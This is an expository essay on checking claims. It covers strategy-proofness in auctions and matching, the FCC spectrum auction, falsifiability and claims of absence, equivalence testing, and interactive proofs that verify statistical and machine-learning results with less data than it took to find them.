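$$\text{regret}_i = \max_{b}\, u_i(b, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i}).$$

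Here $u_i$ is bidder $i$'s gain, measured by their true values $v_i$, when they bid $b$ or $v_i$ and everyone else bids $v_{-i}$. Regret is zero for a strategy-proof auction but usually slightly positive for a trained network, so someone has to work out its size.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual estimates of how much a bidder can gain by lying are far too low, in some models by a factor of several hundred. With 1,000 possible bids for each of ten items, each bidder has $10^{30}$ possible lies, so researchers search for profitable ones by starting from random bids and improving them step by step. For one system with five bidders and ten items, a three-hour search found a gain of 0.00015, while a 217-hour search found 0.00524. Such a search can take far longer than training the auction, so here checking is harder than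 producing. Finding a profitable lie proves that the auction is not strategy-proof, but failing to find one proves very little. The paper suggests a much faster first test that changes the bid on one item at a time. It requires only 10,000 lies per bidder, though it can miss a gain that comes from lying about several items together.

A designer can avoid the search by building strategy-proofness into the system. In *MenuNet* (2026), by Sun and Yokoo, a neural network gives each student a menu of schools, each available with some probability. The student gets the available school they ranked highest. The student's own ranking has no effect on the menu, so an honest ranking is best for the same reason that an honest bid is best in a second-price auction. A checker only has to confirm which data the network receives and how the menu is used, and can ignore the network's thousands of internal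 numbers. This check doesn't cover the fairness of the assignments, which Sun and Yokoo study in experiments.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025, *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*) use language models to write mechanisms as readable programs, then apply a human-written repair step. In one of their auctions, strategy-proofness requires that a winner who raises their bid still wins. The repair step raises the winner's price to the point above which they always win. One proof about the repair step therefore covers every program the models write. However, some auctions lose revenue because nobody can afford the repaired price.

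Another approach is to let AI search freely and check what it finds. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2026) considers where to put a facility, such as a clinic, when residents might lie about where they live to bring it closer. Language models developed the search for good rules, and a separate program either certified that a rule was strategy-proof or returned locations where it failed. For three residents on a ring road, the best certified rule keeps the expected total distance within 10.8% of the minimum, compared with 25% for an earlier rule. A second certificate, based on the duality theorem used to certify the employment agency's plan, shows that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee less than 5.9%. Accepting the 10.8% and 5.9% figures doesn't require trusting the language models. A finer search gave a figure of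 7.2%, but it used rounded arithmetic, so that figure lacks the same guarantee.

AI can also search for cases where existing mechanisms do badly. When one buyer meets one seller, a simple rule is to toss a coin to decide who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) reports a case in which ideal trading would produce 2.0749 times the gains that this rule does. In the worst case known before, the ratio was about 2.02. A reader can confirm the new case by calculation, but worse cases may exist.

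One property of a mechanism can be much easier to check than another. AI models wrote the first draft of the mechanism in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026), and Ma, Tao and Wang then checked every argument by hand. Suppose two heirs are dividing some furniture, and each nominates one item. If they nominate different items, each gets the one they nominated, and if they nominate the same item, a coin toss decides who gets it. Every other item is equally likely to go to either heir. Nominating an item raises an heir's chance of getting it by one half, whatever the other heir does, so each heir does best by nominating the item they value most.

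Ma and colleagues also prove a fairness guarantee for any number of people. Each person gets at least one-sixth of the most they could secure by dividing everything into piles, one per person, and taking the pile they value least. The guarantee holds however the random draws turn out, and its proof takes up most of the paper.

Some mechanisms are too complicated for any of these methods. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) uses a language model to write hospital policies and scores them on simulated providers who respond in their own interest. A high score is some evidence that a policy is hard to exploit, but real hospitals may respond in ways that the simulated providers did not.

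### Fitting television stations into fewer channels

A mechanism may also require difficult calculations every time someone uses it. In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used an auction to buy broadcasting rights from television stations and sell the freed spectrum for wireless internet. The auction raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters. The stations that didn't sell had to fit into the remaining channels without interfering with each other.

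*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) describes how the purchases worked. The FCC offered each station a high price and lowered it step by step. Before each reduction, software checked whether the station could share the remaining channels with all the stations that had already declined to sell. If it could, the price fell, and the owner could accept the new price or leave the auction and keep broadcasting. If it couldn't, the price stopped falling and the FCC had to buy at that price.

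Finding a channel for every station is NP-complete, as is choosing which programmes to close. The team built a program called SATFC and tested it on 10,000 of the harder problems from simulated auctions, with a limit of one minute each. It found plans for 9,482, proved that 121 had none, and ran out of time on the other 397. It was fast partly because it reused earlier answers. If a group of stations fits, so does any smaller group within it, and if a group doesn't fit, adding stations won't make it fit.

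The auction treated a timeout as if no plan existed. When wrong, this assumption could make the FCC pay too much, but it could never leave a station without a channel. In national simulations, SATFC solved 99.9% of all the problems, including the easy ones, while a simple program that never moved other stations to make room solved 98.0%. The purchases cost 3.55 times as much with the simple program, or about $5.1 billion more. Tim Roughgarden concludes in his lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), that without such advanced software the FCC would have needed a different auction format.

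VCG would have been a poor substitute because it needs the best possible channel plan, which Newman and colleagues couldn't calculate for the whole country even with several days of computing. An approximate plan would have been a problem too, because VCG payments are generally not strategy-proof when the optimisation is approximate (*MIRT*, 2026).

### Rules that participants can check for themselves

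A falling price also lets a station owner see why honesty is best without studying a proof. Suppose a station is worth $10 million to its owner. While the offer is higher than this, staying in can't leave the owner worse off, because they will either sell for more than $10 million or leave later and keep the station. Once the offer drops below $10 million, leaving is at least as good as any result of staying. The owner doesn't have to think about other bidders or the software. This reasoning also holds if a price stops falling only because the software ran out of time.

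The economist Shengwu Li calls a mechanism *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where a participant might depart from honest behaviour, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. The sealed second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who values an item at £100 and bids £100 might lose and gain nothing, while a bid of £90 might win at a price of £10. To see that £100 is the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid.

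Deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof either. If s1 ranks honestly, s1 might end up at C, while ranking B first might secure B. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed in *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) that no rule that always produces stable assignments can avoid this problem in general. Letting students take turns choosing from the remaining places is obviously strategy-proof, and *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) reports Li's finding that most mistakes vanish under this system. But if s3 chooses first and s1 second, s3 takes B and s1 takes A, which leaves s2 with C even though s2 and A are each other's first choice.

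Participants may also wonder whether the organiser is following the rules. After a sealed second-price auction, a seller who received bids of £100 and £80 could charge the winner £99 by lying about the second bid, and the winner couldn't tell. Mohammad Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism *credible* if the organiser can't profit from breaking the rules in ways that no participant could detect. A first-price auction prevents this fraud because winners pay their own bid, but it gives bidders a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. Akbarpour and Li proved that a revenue-maximising auction cannot be sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible at once. A proof about the published rule is therefore of limited use to a bidder who can't check that the seller followed it.

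### Participants who misreport anyway

People may misreport their preferences even when a theorem shows that honesty is their best policy. Such misreporting is hard to measure because researchers usually can't see what participants really want. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek solved this problem by choosing the payoffs themselves. For *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018), they recruited 1,714 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings for the 2017 residency match, which uses a version of deferred acceptance to assign graduates to hospitals.

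Each student ranked five imaginary residency programmes and received a gift card whose value depended on where they were matched. The students knew the values and were told that the experiment used the same algorithm as the real match. The best strategy was to list all five programmes in order of value, but 23.3% didn't. Most of them put the programmes in the wrong order, and others left some out. The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Misreporting didn't cause the whole difference, because students who were randomly assigned low test scores misreported more and also had worse chances. The students were highly educated and had just used the same system to make a career decision, so lack of practice or ability seems unlikely to explain most of the mistakes.

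People behave similarly in real matches. Barthe and colleagues cite a study of Israel's match for graduate programmes in psychology, in which nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences. They also quote research on Denver and New Orleans, where officials told parents to list schools in their true order of preference. Many parents had heard this advice, but few trusted it.

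This weakens one of the main arguments for strategy-proof school choice, which is that it puts families who don't know how to strategize on an equal footing with those who do. In the experiment, misreporting was more common among students who did worse on a reasoning test. If the same is true of parents, sophisticated families will keep some of their advantage after the rule changes.

Some apparent mistakes may be sensible choices by people whose preferences the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem assumes that students care only about which school they get. A student who would also be upset by a rejection from their first choice might prefer to rank a safer school first, and deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof for that student. The furniture rule assumes that an item's value doesn't depend on what else the heir receives, which is wrong for a pair of matching chairs.

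Administrators can break the guarantee by limiting how many schools a student may list, as many school systems do. If the limit in the three-school example were two, an honest s3 would list B and A, be rejected by both, and have no place. Listing B and C would get s3 into C. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) cites Chicago, Singapore and Turkey as examples of places with such limits. It also cites evidence that college applicants in Chile leave out choices they are unlikely to get even when they have room on the list, so removing the limit wouldn't necessarily make everyone honest.

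Strategy-proofness also covers only one bidder lying at a time. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at £100 and £80. If both are honest, the first pays £80. If the second agrees to bid nothing, the first pays nothing, and they can share the £80 the seller loses. Similarly, someone who owned several television stations could withdraw one from the FCC's auction even when the offer was good. That station would then need a channel, which could make it harder to find channels for the owner's other stations and stop the prices offered for them from falling.

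## Claims that something exists, that something always holds, and that something is absent

A single case in which an applicant gains by lying shows that an admissions rule isn't strategy-proof, but confirming that a rule is strategy-proof can take a mathematical proof. The difference in difficulty can be just as large for claims about the world, which usually can't be proved mathematically. One black swan proves the existence claim "some swans are black" and refutes the universal claim "all swans are white". "There are no black swans in this country" is also a universal claim, because it means that no search of the country, however thorough, would find one.

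The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this asymmetry in the 1930s. The logical empiricists held that a statement is meaningful only if observations could verify it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper objected that this test accepts "unicorns exist", which nobody can show to be false, because a unicorn missing from one place may be somewhere else. The test also rejects "all swans are white", which nobody can conclusively verify, and it rejects scientific laws for the same reason, since they have the same form. Popper proposed that scientific statements should be ones that observations could contradict.

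### Blaming an assumption

As *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, the French physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued that refutation is difficult because scientists can test hypotheses only in groups. A prediction follows from a theory together with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, some part of the group is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which part. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument well beyond physics, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis.

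One famous experiment compared the speed of light in air and water to decide whether light consists of particles or waves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that the actual result was a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Concluding anything about the speed of light from that required many further assumptions.

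Blaming an assumption is sometimes correct. In the 1840s Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier suggested that the theory was right and the list of planets was incomplete, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune less than one degree from its predicted position. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and the fault turned out to lie in Newton's theory.

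Someone who believes that minimum-wage rises never reduce employment can likewise blame a fall in employment on a recession. A checker can work out what else would be true if the excuse were correct. A recession should also have lowered employment in similar regions nearby that didn't change their minimum wage, and employment figures for those regions are usually easy to find.

### Claims that may never be settled

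Popper's distinction is too coarse for some claims, and philosophers including Kevin Kelly and Konstantin Genin have worked out a finer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) defines its terms for an observer who watches an endless sequence of events. A claim is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, the observer will eventually see something that proves it. It is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, the observer will eventually see something that disproves it. A claim with both properties is *decidable*.

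"Some raven is not black" is verifiable, "all ravens are black" is refutable, and "the first hundred ravens are black" is decidable. The verifiable and refutable classes resemble NP and coNP, except that they put no limit on how long the evidence takes to arrive. In the halting problem, as Genin and Kelly (2017) point out in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, someone watching an unknown program can verify that it halts but not that it never will.

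Refutability is stricter than Popper's requirement that some possible observation would contradict the claim. Suppose a minister says that a new railway will lose money this year and make a profit in some later year. A profit this year would contradict that, so the claim meets Popper's requirement. But if the railway loses money every year, nobody will ever be able to show that the minister was wrong. Changing "in some later year" to "within five years" makes the claim decidable.

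Other claims are decidable only *in the limit*. Suppose someone claims that exactly two people will ever have a severe reaction to a new vaccine. An observer could answer "true" whenever the count is two and "false" otherwise. They will change their answer at most twice and eventually settle on the right one. But if the claim is true, they will never know that the count has stopped rising.

Critics have long objected that a method guaranteed to be right eventually can behave in any way in the meantime. One reply is to prefer methods that change their answer as rarely as possible. Someone who accepts "all ravens are black" until a raven of another colour appears will change their mind at most once. Someone who sees only black ravens but insists that a white one is coming may change their mind twice, once when they give up and again if a white raven then appears. Someone who waits for proof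 will never reach an answer if all ravens are black. Preferring fewer changes is a decent argument for provisionally accepting a universal claim that has survived many tests, but it ignores the harm a mistake can do. For example, people who accept that a new drug is safe may change their minds only after it has killed somebody.

### Claims about chances

A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, so no series of flips strictly contradicts the claim that a coin is fair. Observations can't strictly contradict most policy claims either. For example, whether one participant finds a job neither proves nor refutes the claim that a training scheme improves people's chances of finding work. Popper thought that scientists had to decide to treat very improbable events as ruled out, but could not say how improbable an event had to be.

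*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin, 2022) examines whether a statistical claim can be falsified at all. A claim is falsifiable if, for any maximum error rate above zero, some test wrongly rejects the claim no more often than that when it is true, and becomes almost certain to reject it as data accumulate when it is false. By this definition, "the coin is fair" is falsifiable but "the coin is biased" isn't, because the bias could always be too small for the data so far to reveal. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes about a hundred times as many flips as telling it from one that lands heads 60% of the time.

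The same reasoning applies to "this policy has no effect". Data can refute the claim that the effect is exactly zero but can't verify it. Genin and Kelly, however, prove a general result implying that data can verify a claim such as "the policy changes the employment rate by less than one percentage point". If the true change is strictly inside that range, a large enough random sample will almost certainly show it. A claim of absence can therefore become verifiable when its author specifies how small an effect counts as none. This doesn't work for every claim, and Genin notes that many causal hypotheses are neither verifiable nor falsifiable in the statistical sense.

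### What a clean record shows

Some claims of absence concern events that haven't happened yet, such as a surgeon's statement that an operation has never killed a patient. If each operation carries a risk $p$ of death, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ operations all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the risk at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

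Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small risks $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p$ is about $3/n$. This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to doctors who read about complication rates of zero. After 50 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be about 6%. After 3,000 it could still be 1 in 1,000, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million operations without a death.

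The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that someone would have noticed every event. If a bank has no defaults on 3,000 mortgages during a housing boom, its evidence is closer to one case than to 3,000, because a single recession could affect all the borrowers. If a hospital loses track of half the patients who have complications, 3,000 cases with no recorded complications count as only 1,500, which doubles the upper limit to 1 in 500.

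An upper limit is also not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that upper limits overstate risk even more when people combine several of them. Suppose a device has ten parts, each part has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, and the device breaks if any part does. Each part has an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, and adding the ten limits gives 1 in 100. But the parts have passed 30,000 tests in total, and if they fail independently, the correct limit for the whole device is still about 1 in 1,000. It would also be unfair to compare the 1% upper limit for a new operation, based on 300 cases without a death, with an observed death rate of 0.5% for an older operation.

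A best guess depends on what people believed before they saw the record, which statisticians express as a *prior*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting estimates. After 3,000 clean cases, three common ones give an expected risk of about 1 in 3,000, about 1 in 6,000, and zero. The paper recommends basing the prior on what is known, such as the death rate from similar operations, and saying so openly instead of trying to be conservative.

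### Searching and finding nothing

How much an empty search shows depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that the search would have found the thing if it were there. Suppose an agency has tried to eradicate an invasive beetle from a district and thinks there is a 40% chance that some remain. Its traps have an 80% chance of catching at least one beetle if any are left, and they catch none.

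Out of 1,000 districts like this one, 400 would still have beetles, and the traps would miss them in 80. The other 600 would have no beetles to catch. The traps would therefore come up empty in 680 districts, and 80 of those, or 12%, would still have beetles. For a prior probability $p$ and a detection probability $d$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

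A second empty survey brings the probability down to 2.6% if it is independent of the first. But if both surveys missed the beetles because nobody put traps in the valley where they live, the second one adds nothing and the probability stays at 12%.

The result depends heavily on the detection probability. If that probability is really 30%, a single empty survey leaves a 32% chance that beetles remain. The agency can estimate the detection probability by releasing marked beetles and seeing how often the traps catch any, although beetles raised in a laboratory may be easier to catch than wild ones. Auditors can also plant errors in a set of accounts to see how many their colleagues miss.

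If nobody sets any traps, the detection probability is zero and the chance that beetles remain is still 40%, even though the agency could truthfully announce that there is no evidence of beetles.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if a result at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. In large samples, this means the estimate is at least about two *standard errors* from zero, where the standard error measures the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. An estimate can fall short of this threshold because the effect is small or because the study was too imprecise to detect it.

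*Equivalence testing* separates these possibilities. The researcher chooses a range of effects too small to matter and tests whether the data rule out effects outside it. The common version, described by Lakens (2017), uses two one-sided tests, one for effects above the range and one for effects below it. At the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to fit inside the range. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side, and the true effect can't be on both sides at once.

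Suppose three studies estimate how much a training scheme raises yearly earnings, and the government considers any effect within £300 of zero too small to matter.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within £300 of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | £200 | £400 | −£458 to £858 | No | No |
| Study B | £50 | £100 | −£115 to £215 | No | Yes |
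| Study C | £60 | £20 | £27 to £93 | Yes | Yes |

Studies A and B give the same result in an ordinary significance test, since both estimates are half a standard error from zero. But Study B is good evidence that the scheme has little effect, while Study A doesn't rule out that it raises earnings by £800 a year. Study C almost certainly found a real effect, but one too small to matter.

This check takes a reader about a minute and doesn't require the data, as long as the authors report the estimate and its standard error. Choosing the range is harder. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes that a narrow range makes the test very likely to fail, while a wide one makes passing it meaningless. Study A would pass with a range of £1,000 either side of zero. Researchers who choose the range after seeing the results can easily pick a convenient one, so an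 outside checker should probably choose their own.

Economists often claim that there is no effect without showing that their data rule out a meaningful one. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, reanalysed the estimates behind 135 such claims from 81 articles in five leading journals. For the average claim, 36–39% of the estimates could not rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The share was 61–63% when the limit was a correlation of 0.1. Both limits were lenient, because more than a quarter of published effects in economics are smaller than a correlation of 0.1.

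A failure means only that the estimate can't rule out an effect, not that there is one, and no standard range suits every subject. Still, the failure rates were much higher than the 11–13% that the typical researcher in Fitzgerald's survey of 62 considered acceptable. The same researchers expected rates of 35–38%, so they already distrusted many of these claims. Abstracts give readers little warning, because more than 72% of the claims in a larger sample had no qualification such as "significant" or "meaningful".

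### Sorting policy claims by their form

Policy claims often combine these forms, and it helps to work out what a single clear case could do before looking for evidence.

| Claim | Form | What one clear case can do | What the checker still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A city cut homelessness with this programme" | Existence | Prove it | An estimate of homelessness without the programme |
| "Minimum-wage rises never cost jobs" | Universal | Refute it | A reason to blame the wage rise and not something else |
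| "This chemical has no effect at low doses" | Universal, and usually statistical | Usually neither | A definition of "low" and of an effect too small to matter |
| "No cheaper option exists" | Absence | Refute it | A complete list of options, or the chance that the search would have found a cheaper one |

The claim about the minimum wage is easier to refute than most, but refuting it may not be very useful. One town where a large rise closed a factory would refute it, whereas a government usually wants to know how many jobs a typical rise eliminates. People who defend the claim that minimum-wage rises rarely eliminate many jobs don't have to explain away the factory, though they need evidence from many places.

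For the chemical, suppose that "no effect" means less than one extra case of a disease per 10,000 people. If nobody ever gets the disease without exposure to the chemical, then by the rule of three, researchers need to observe 30,000 exposed people and find no cases. If 1% of people get it anyway, researchers have to compare exposed and unexposed groups, and each group would need more than five million people, even if the disease were equally common in both. Regulators therefore can't rely on observing the public to show that small risks are absent.

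"No cheaper option exists" can be easy to confirm if people have fully specified the options, as with the employment agency whose multipliers proved that no plan was better. Otherwise, a critic can refute the claim by finding one cheaper option that does the same job, while the official who made it can only search and report finding none. If there was a 50% chance that a cheaper option existed, and the search had a 60% chance of finding it if it did, there is still a 29% chance that one exists after the search finds nothing.

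Ordinary wording can make a universal claim look like an existence claim. "It worked there, so it works" goes from a result in one city to a claim with no place or date. Even perfect evidence about the first city is little evidence about the rest. A programme that moved homeless people into vacant flats, for example, may fail in a city that has none. "It works wherever there are enough vacant flats" is a more useful claim, because a mayor can count the flats and a single failure in a city with plenty would count against it. Words such as "proven" and "safe" cause the same problem when nobody states where, for whom or at what dose.

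"There is a safe dose of this chemical" also looks like an existence claim, but it means that some dose harms nobody. One unharmed person doesn't prove the claim, and its defenders can respond to any case of harm by suggesting a lower dose. If they have to name the dose in advance, a single confirmed case of harm at that dose proves them wrong.

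## Checking a statistical conclusion with less data than it took to find

Naming a dose in advance makes a claim about its safety easier to refute. Fixing a claim in advance also reduces the data needed to test it. Researchers therefore often set aside some data, called *held-out data*, while they search for a result, and use it only to test what they find.

### Why searching takes more data than testing

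Suppose an employment agency wants a rule that predicts which jobseekers will still be out of work in a year. A consultant proposes one, and the agency tests it on n jobseekers drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the rule's accuracy in the sample differs from its true accuracy by more than τ:

$$P(\text{error} > \tau) \le 2e^{-2n\tau^2}.$$

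If the agency wants to be within five percentage points with 95% confidence, 738 jobseekers are enough, however many there are in the country.

Now suppose the consultant found the rule by trying 10,000 rules on 738 jobseekers and keeping the best. Even if every rule were as useless as a coin toss, the best one would probably get about 57% of the predictions right. To avoid being fooled, the consultant needs all 10,000 measured accuracies to be close to the truth at once. The chance that at least one of k measurements is off is at most k times the limit for a single one. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ gives

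$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\tau^2}.$$

For 10,000 rules this is about 2,580 jobseekers, only 3.5 times as many as for one rule.

This formula requires the consultant to list all the rules before looking at the data. Most analysts choose what to try next after seeing earlier results, and choosing this way can be far more misleading. Suppose the consultant has 1,000 useless yes-or-no clues about each of the 738 jobseekers. The consultant measures how often each clue agrees with the outcome, reverses those that agree less than half the time, and predicts by majority vote of all 1,000. The combined rule will get about 82% of these jobseekers right and about 50% of any others. The formula doesn't cover this rule, because the consultant used the data to decide which clues to reverse.

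One precaution is to collect a fresh sample for every question, but the data needed then grows in proportion to the number of questions. Ngo and Kim (2026) explain in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* that better methods can answer k *adaptive* questions, which depend on earlier answers, with roughly √k/τ² samples. Other researchers have shown that this growth with √k is about the best possible.

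The agency avoids this problem because the consultant's rule is fixed before the agency draws its own sample, so 738 new jobseekers are enough however the consultant found the rule. But if the agency reports the score, and the consultant adjusts the rule and asks for another test on the same people, the questions become adaptive again.

### Proving that no similar rule does much better

The agency's test can show that a rule is wrong about 12% of the time, but not whether another rule of the same kind would do much better. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how an untrusted producer could prove that a rule is nearly the best in its family. The paper calls this *PAC verification*, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. An honest producer should almost always convince the checker,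 and a dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, should have only a small chance of getting a poor rule accepted.

A short certificate can sometimes prove that no rule in the family does much better than the one proposed, just as the multipliers proved that no mix of training places and subsidised jobs was better. Consider rules that predict long-term unemployment for everyone above some cutoff age. Suppose 10% of jobseekers are under 30 and stay unemployed, while another 10% are over 50 and find work. A cutoff of 30 or more gets the first group wrong, and a cutoff below 30 gets the second group wrong. So every cutoff is wrong for at least 10% of jobseekers, and a rule that is wrong for 12% is within two points of the best. The certificate is just a description of the two groups, and the checker only has to estimate their sizes.

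If the country has d regions, each with its own cutoff, finding good cutoffs takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a checker can test all d certificates together with about √d samples. These certificates guarantee only that the rule's error is at most about twice the minimum, but finding a rule that meets this weaker standard still takes about d samples.

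The saving isn't universal, because Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a family of rules for which checking takes nearly as many samples as learning. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) reports a later result that limits the saving for every family. The checker always needs at least about √d/ε² samples, where d measures how flexible the family is and ε is the permitted gap from the best rule.

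Another of their protocols is useful when outcomes are expensive to observe. Suppose the agency has files on 10,000 former jobseekers but would have to trace each person to learn whether they found work. It traces 300 of them, chosen at random, then pays a firm to trace all 10,000 without revealing which 300 it has already traced. If the firm gets 100 answers wrong, there is only about a 5% chance that none of those errors is among the 300. The chance would be about the same with a million files if the agency still traced 300 people and the firm still got 1% of its answers wrong.

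### Catching a false claim about how payments are spread

Some claims describe a whole population instead of a rule. Suppose a government makes payments to accounts numbered from one to a million, and an auditor who can draw payments at random wants to know how many accounts receive any. This is hard to estimate because the sample will miss many accounts that receive few payments. If some accounts receive almost none, the number can't be estimated reliably, so the theory covers only cases where every receiving account gets at least a millionth of the payments. Measuring *entropy*, which is higher when the payments are spread more evenly, is hard for a similar reason.

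*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) showed that checking a claimed value can take much less data than estimating it. With N possible accounts, estimating either quantity takes about N/log N samples, while checking takes about √N. For a million accounts, that is about 72,000 samples to estimate and 1,000 to check. These figures leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, which may cancel the saving at this size.

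An honest producer in the 2022 version would have needed an impractically long computation. Herman and Rothblum (2023), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, reduced the producer's work to little more than N steps. Suppose a ministry claims that the payments are spread equally over 500,000 accounts. In this simple case their method works as follows:

1. The auditor makes 10,000 draws, tossing a coin before each. On heads the auditor draws a payment and notes the account number. On tails the auditor picks a random number from one to a million.
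2. The auditor sends the ministry all 10,000 numbers but not the coin tosses. The ministry marks each account as receiving payments or not.
3. The auditor checks that the ministry has marked every account from a real payment as receiving, along with about half of the random numbers.
4. The auditor draws 5,000 new payments and counts how many went to accounts that the real draws in step 1 had already found. If the claim is true, there should be about 5,000 × 5,000/500,000 = 50 such repeats.

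If 750,000 accounts actually receive equal shares, about three-quarters of the random numbers belong to receiving accounts. To get this down to half, the ministry has to deny that about a third of those accounts receive anything. Each receiving account on the list has a 57% chance of having come from a real payment, but the ministry can't tell which ones did, and denying a single real payment exposes the lie.

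If only 250,000 accounts receive payments, the ministry can pass step 3 by marking some unused accounts as receiving. It runs no risk in doing so, because the unused accounts can only have come from the random numbers. But step 4 will then produce about 100 repeats instead of 50.

The ministry might also be right about the number of accounts but wrong that they receive equal shares. Unequal shares make repeats more common, so step 4 would produce more than 50 on average. Unequal shares could still produce an average of 50 repeats only if the ministry paid more than 500,000 accounts, which the auditor would detect in step 3. For more complicated claims, the ministry states each account's approximate share of the payments, and the auditor runs both tests separately for each size of share.

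This method requires the auditor to keep its coin tosses secret and to send real account numbers to a ministry it doesn't trust. The protocol in Herman's *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (2024) avoids both, because the auditor sends only random numbers unrelated to the sample. It takes about $N^{2/3}$ samples, or 10,000 for a million accounts, according to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026). That paper also proves that if the auditor's messages must reveal almost nothing about any individual, secret coin tosses no longer give an advantage in a single exchange of messages.

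Proving that payments are not spread evenly can take far fewer samples. Du and colleagues describe recent work in which the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of accounts. In one method, the auditor sends the ministry either the account number from a real payment or an account number chosen at random, and the ministry guesses which it is. If the payments go equally to half the accounts, the ministry can guess right 75% of the time. If they go equally to all of them, it can do no better than 50%. About a hundred rounds are enough to distinguish the two cases, whether there are a million accounts or a billion.

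*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) extends checking with about √N samples to almost any property that a computer could efficiently assess from a full description of the population, such as whether a distribution of incomes has a single peak. The method assumes that the producer can't break a standard kind of cryptography.

### Certificates that anyone can check

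The auditor can't use the ministry's answers to convince anyone else. Ngo and Kim remove this limitation for many kinds of statistical analysis. In their method, the producer publishes a conclusion and a certificate once, and anyone with a modest sample can check them.

The method applies to procedures that learn about a population by asking what share of it has some characteristic, such as "what share of jobseekers under 30 find work within six months?" Each question may depend on the earlier answers. Many machine-learning methods can take this form. For a procedure that makes no random choices, the certificate is simply the list of answers, and checking works like this:

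1. The checker reruns the procedure, using the published answers instead of data. This reveals every question and shows whether the procedure really leads to the published conclusion.
2. The checker draws a sample from their own population and uses it to estimate all the answers.
3. The checker accepts if every published answer is close enough to the checker's own estimate.

The producer had to choose the questions one at a time, but the checker has the complete list before drawing a sample, so the checker can use the smaller sample-size bound for questions fixed in advance. If we ignore constants and the less important logarithmic factors, finding a result through k adaptive questions takes about √k/τ² samples, and checking it takes about log(k)/τ².

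| Questions (k) | Permitted error (τ) | Samples to find | Samples to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 40,000 | 3,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 400,000 | 5,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 92,000 |

The real sample sizes are larger. In Ngo and Kim's proof, both sides have to estimate each answer to within τ/3, which multiplies the sample sizes by nine. With Hoeffding's inequality and a 5% risk of error, the checker in the second row would need about 23,000 people. A permitted error of five percentage points is also too large for many policy questions, since a training scheme that raised employment by two points might well be worth having.

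If τ is 0.05, the checker accepts answers that differ from their own estimates by up to 3.3 percentage points. If the published share of young jobseekers who find work is 40%, a checker whose sample gives 42% accepts that answer, and one whose sample gives 44% rejects the certificate. Because the checker's own estimate is within 1.7 points of the true value in their population, every accepted answer is within five points of it.

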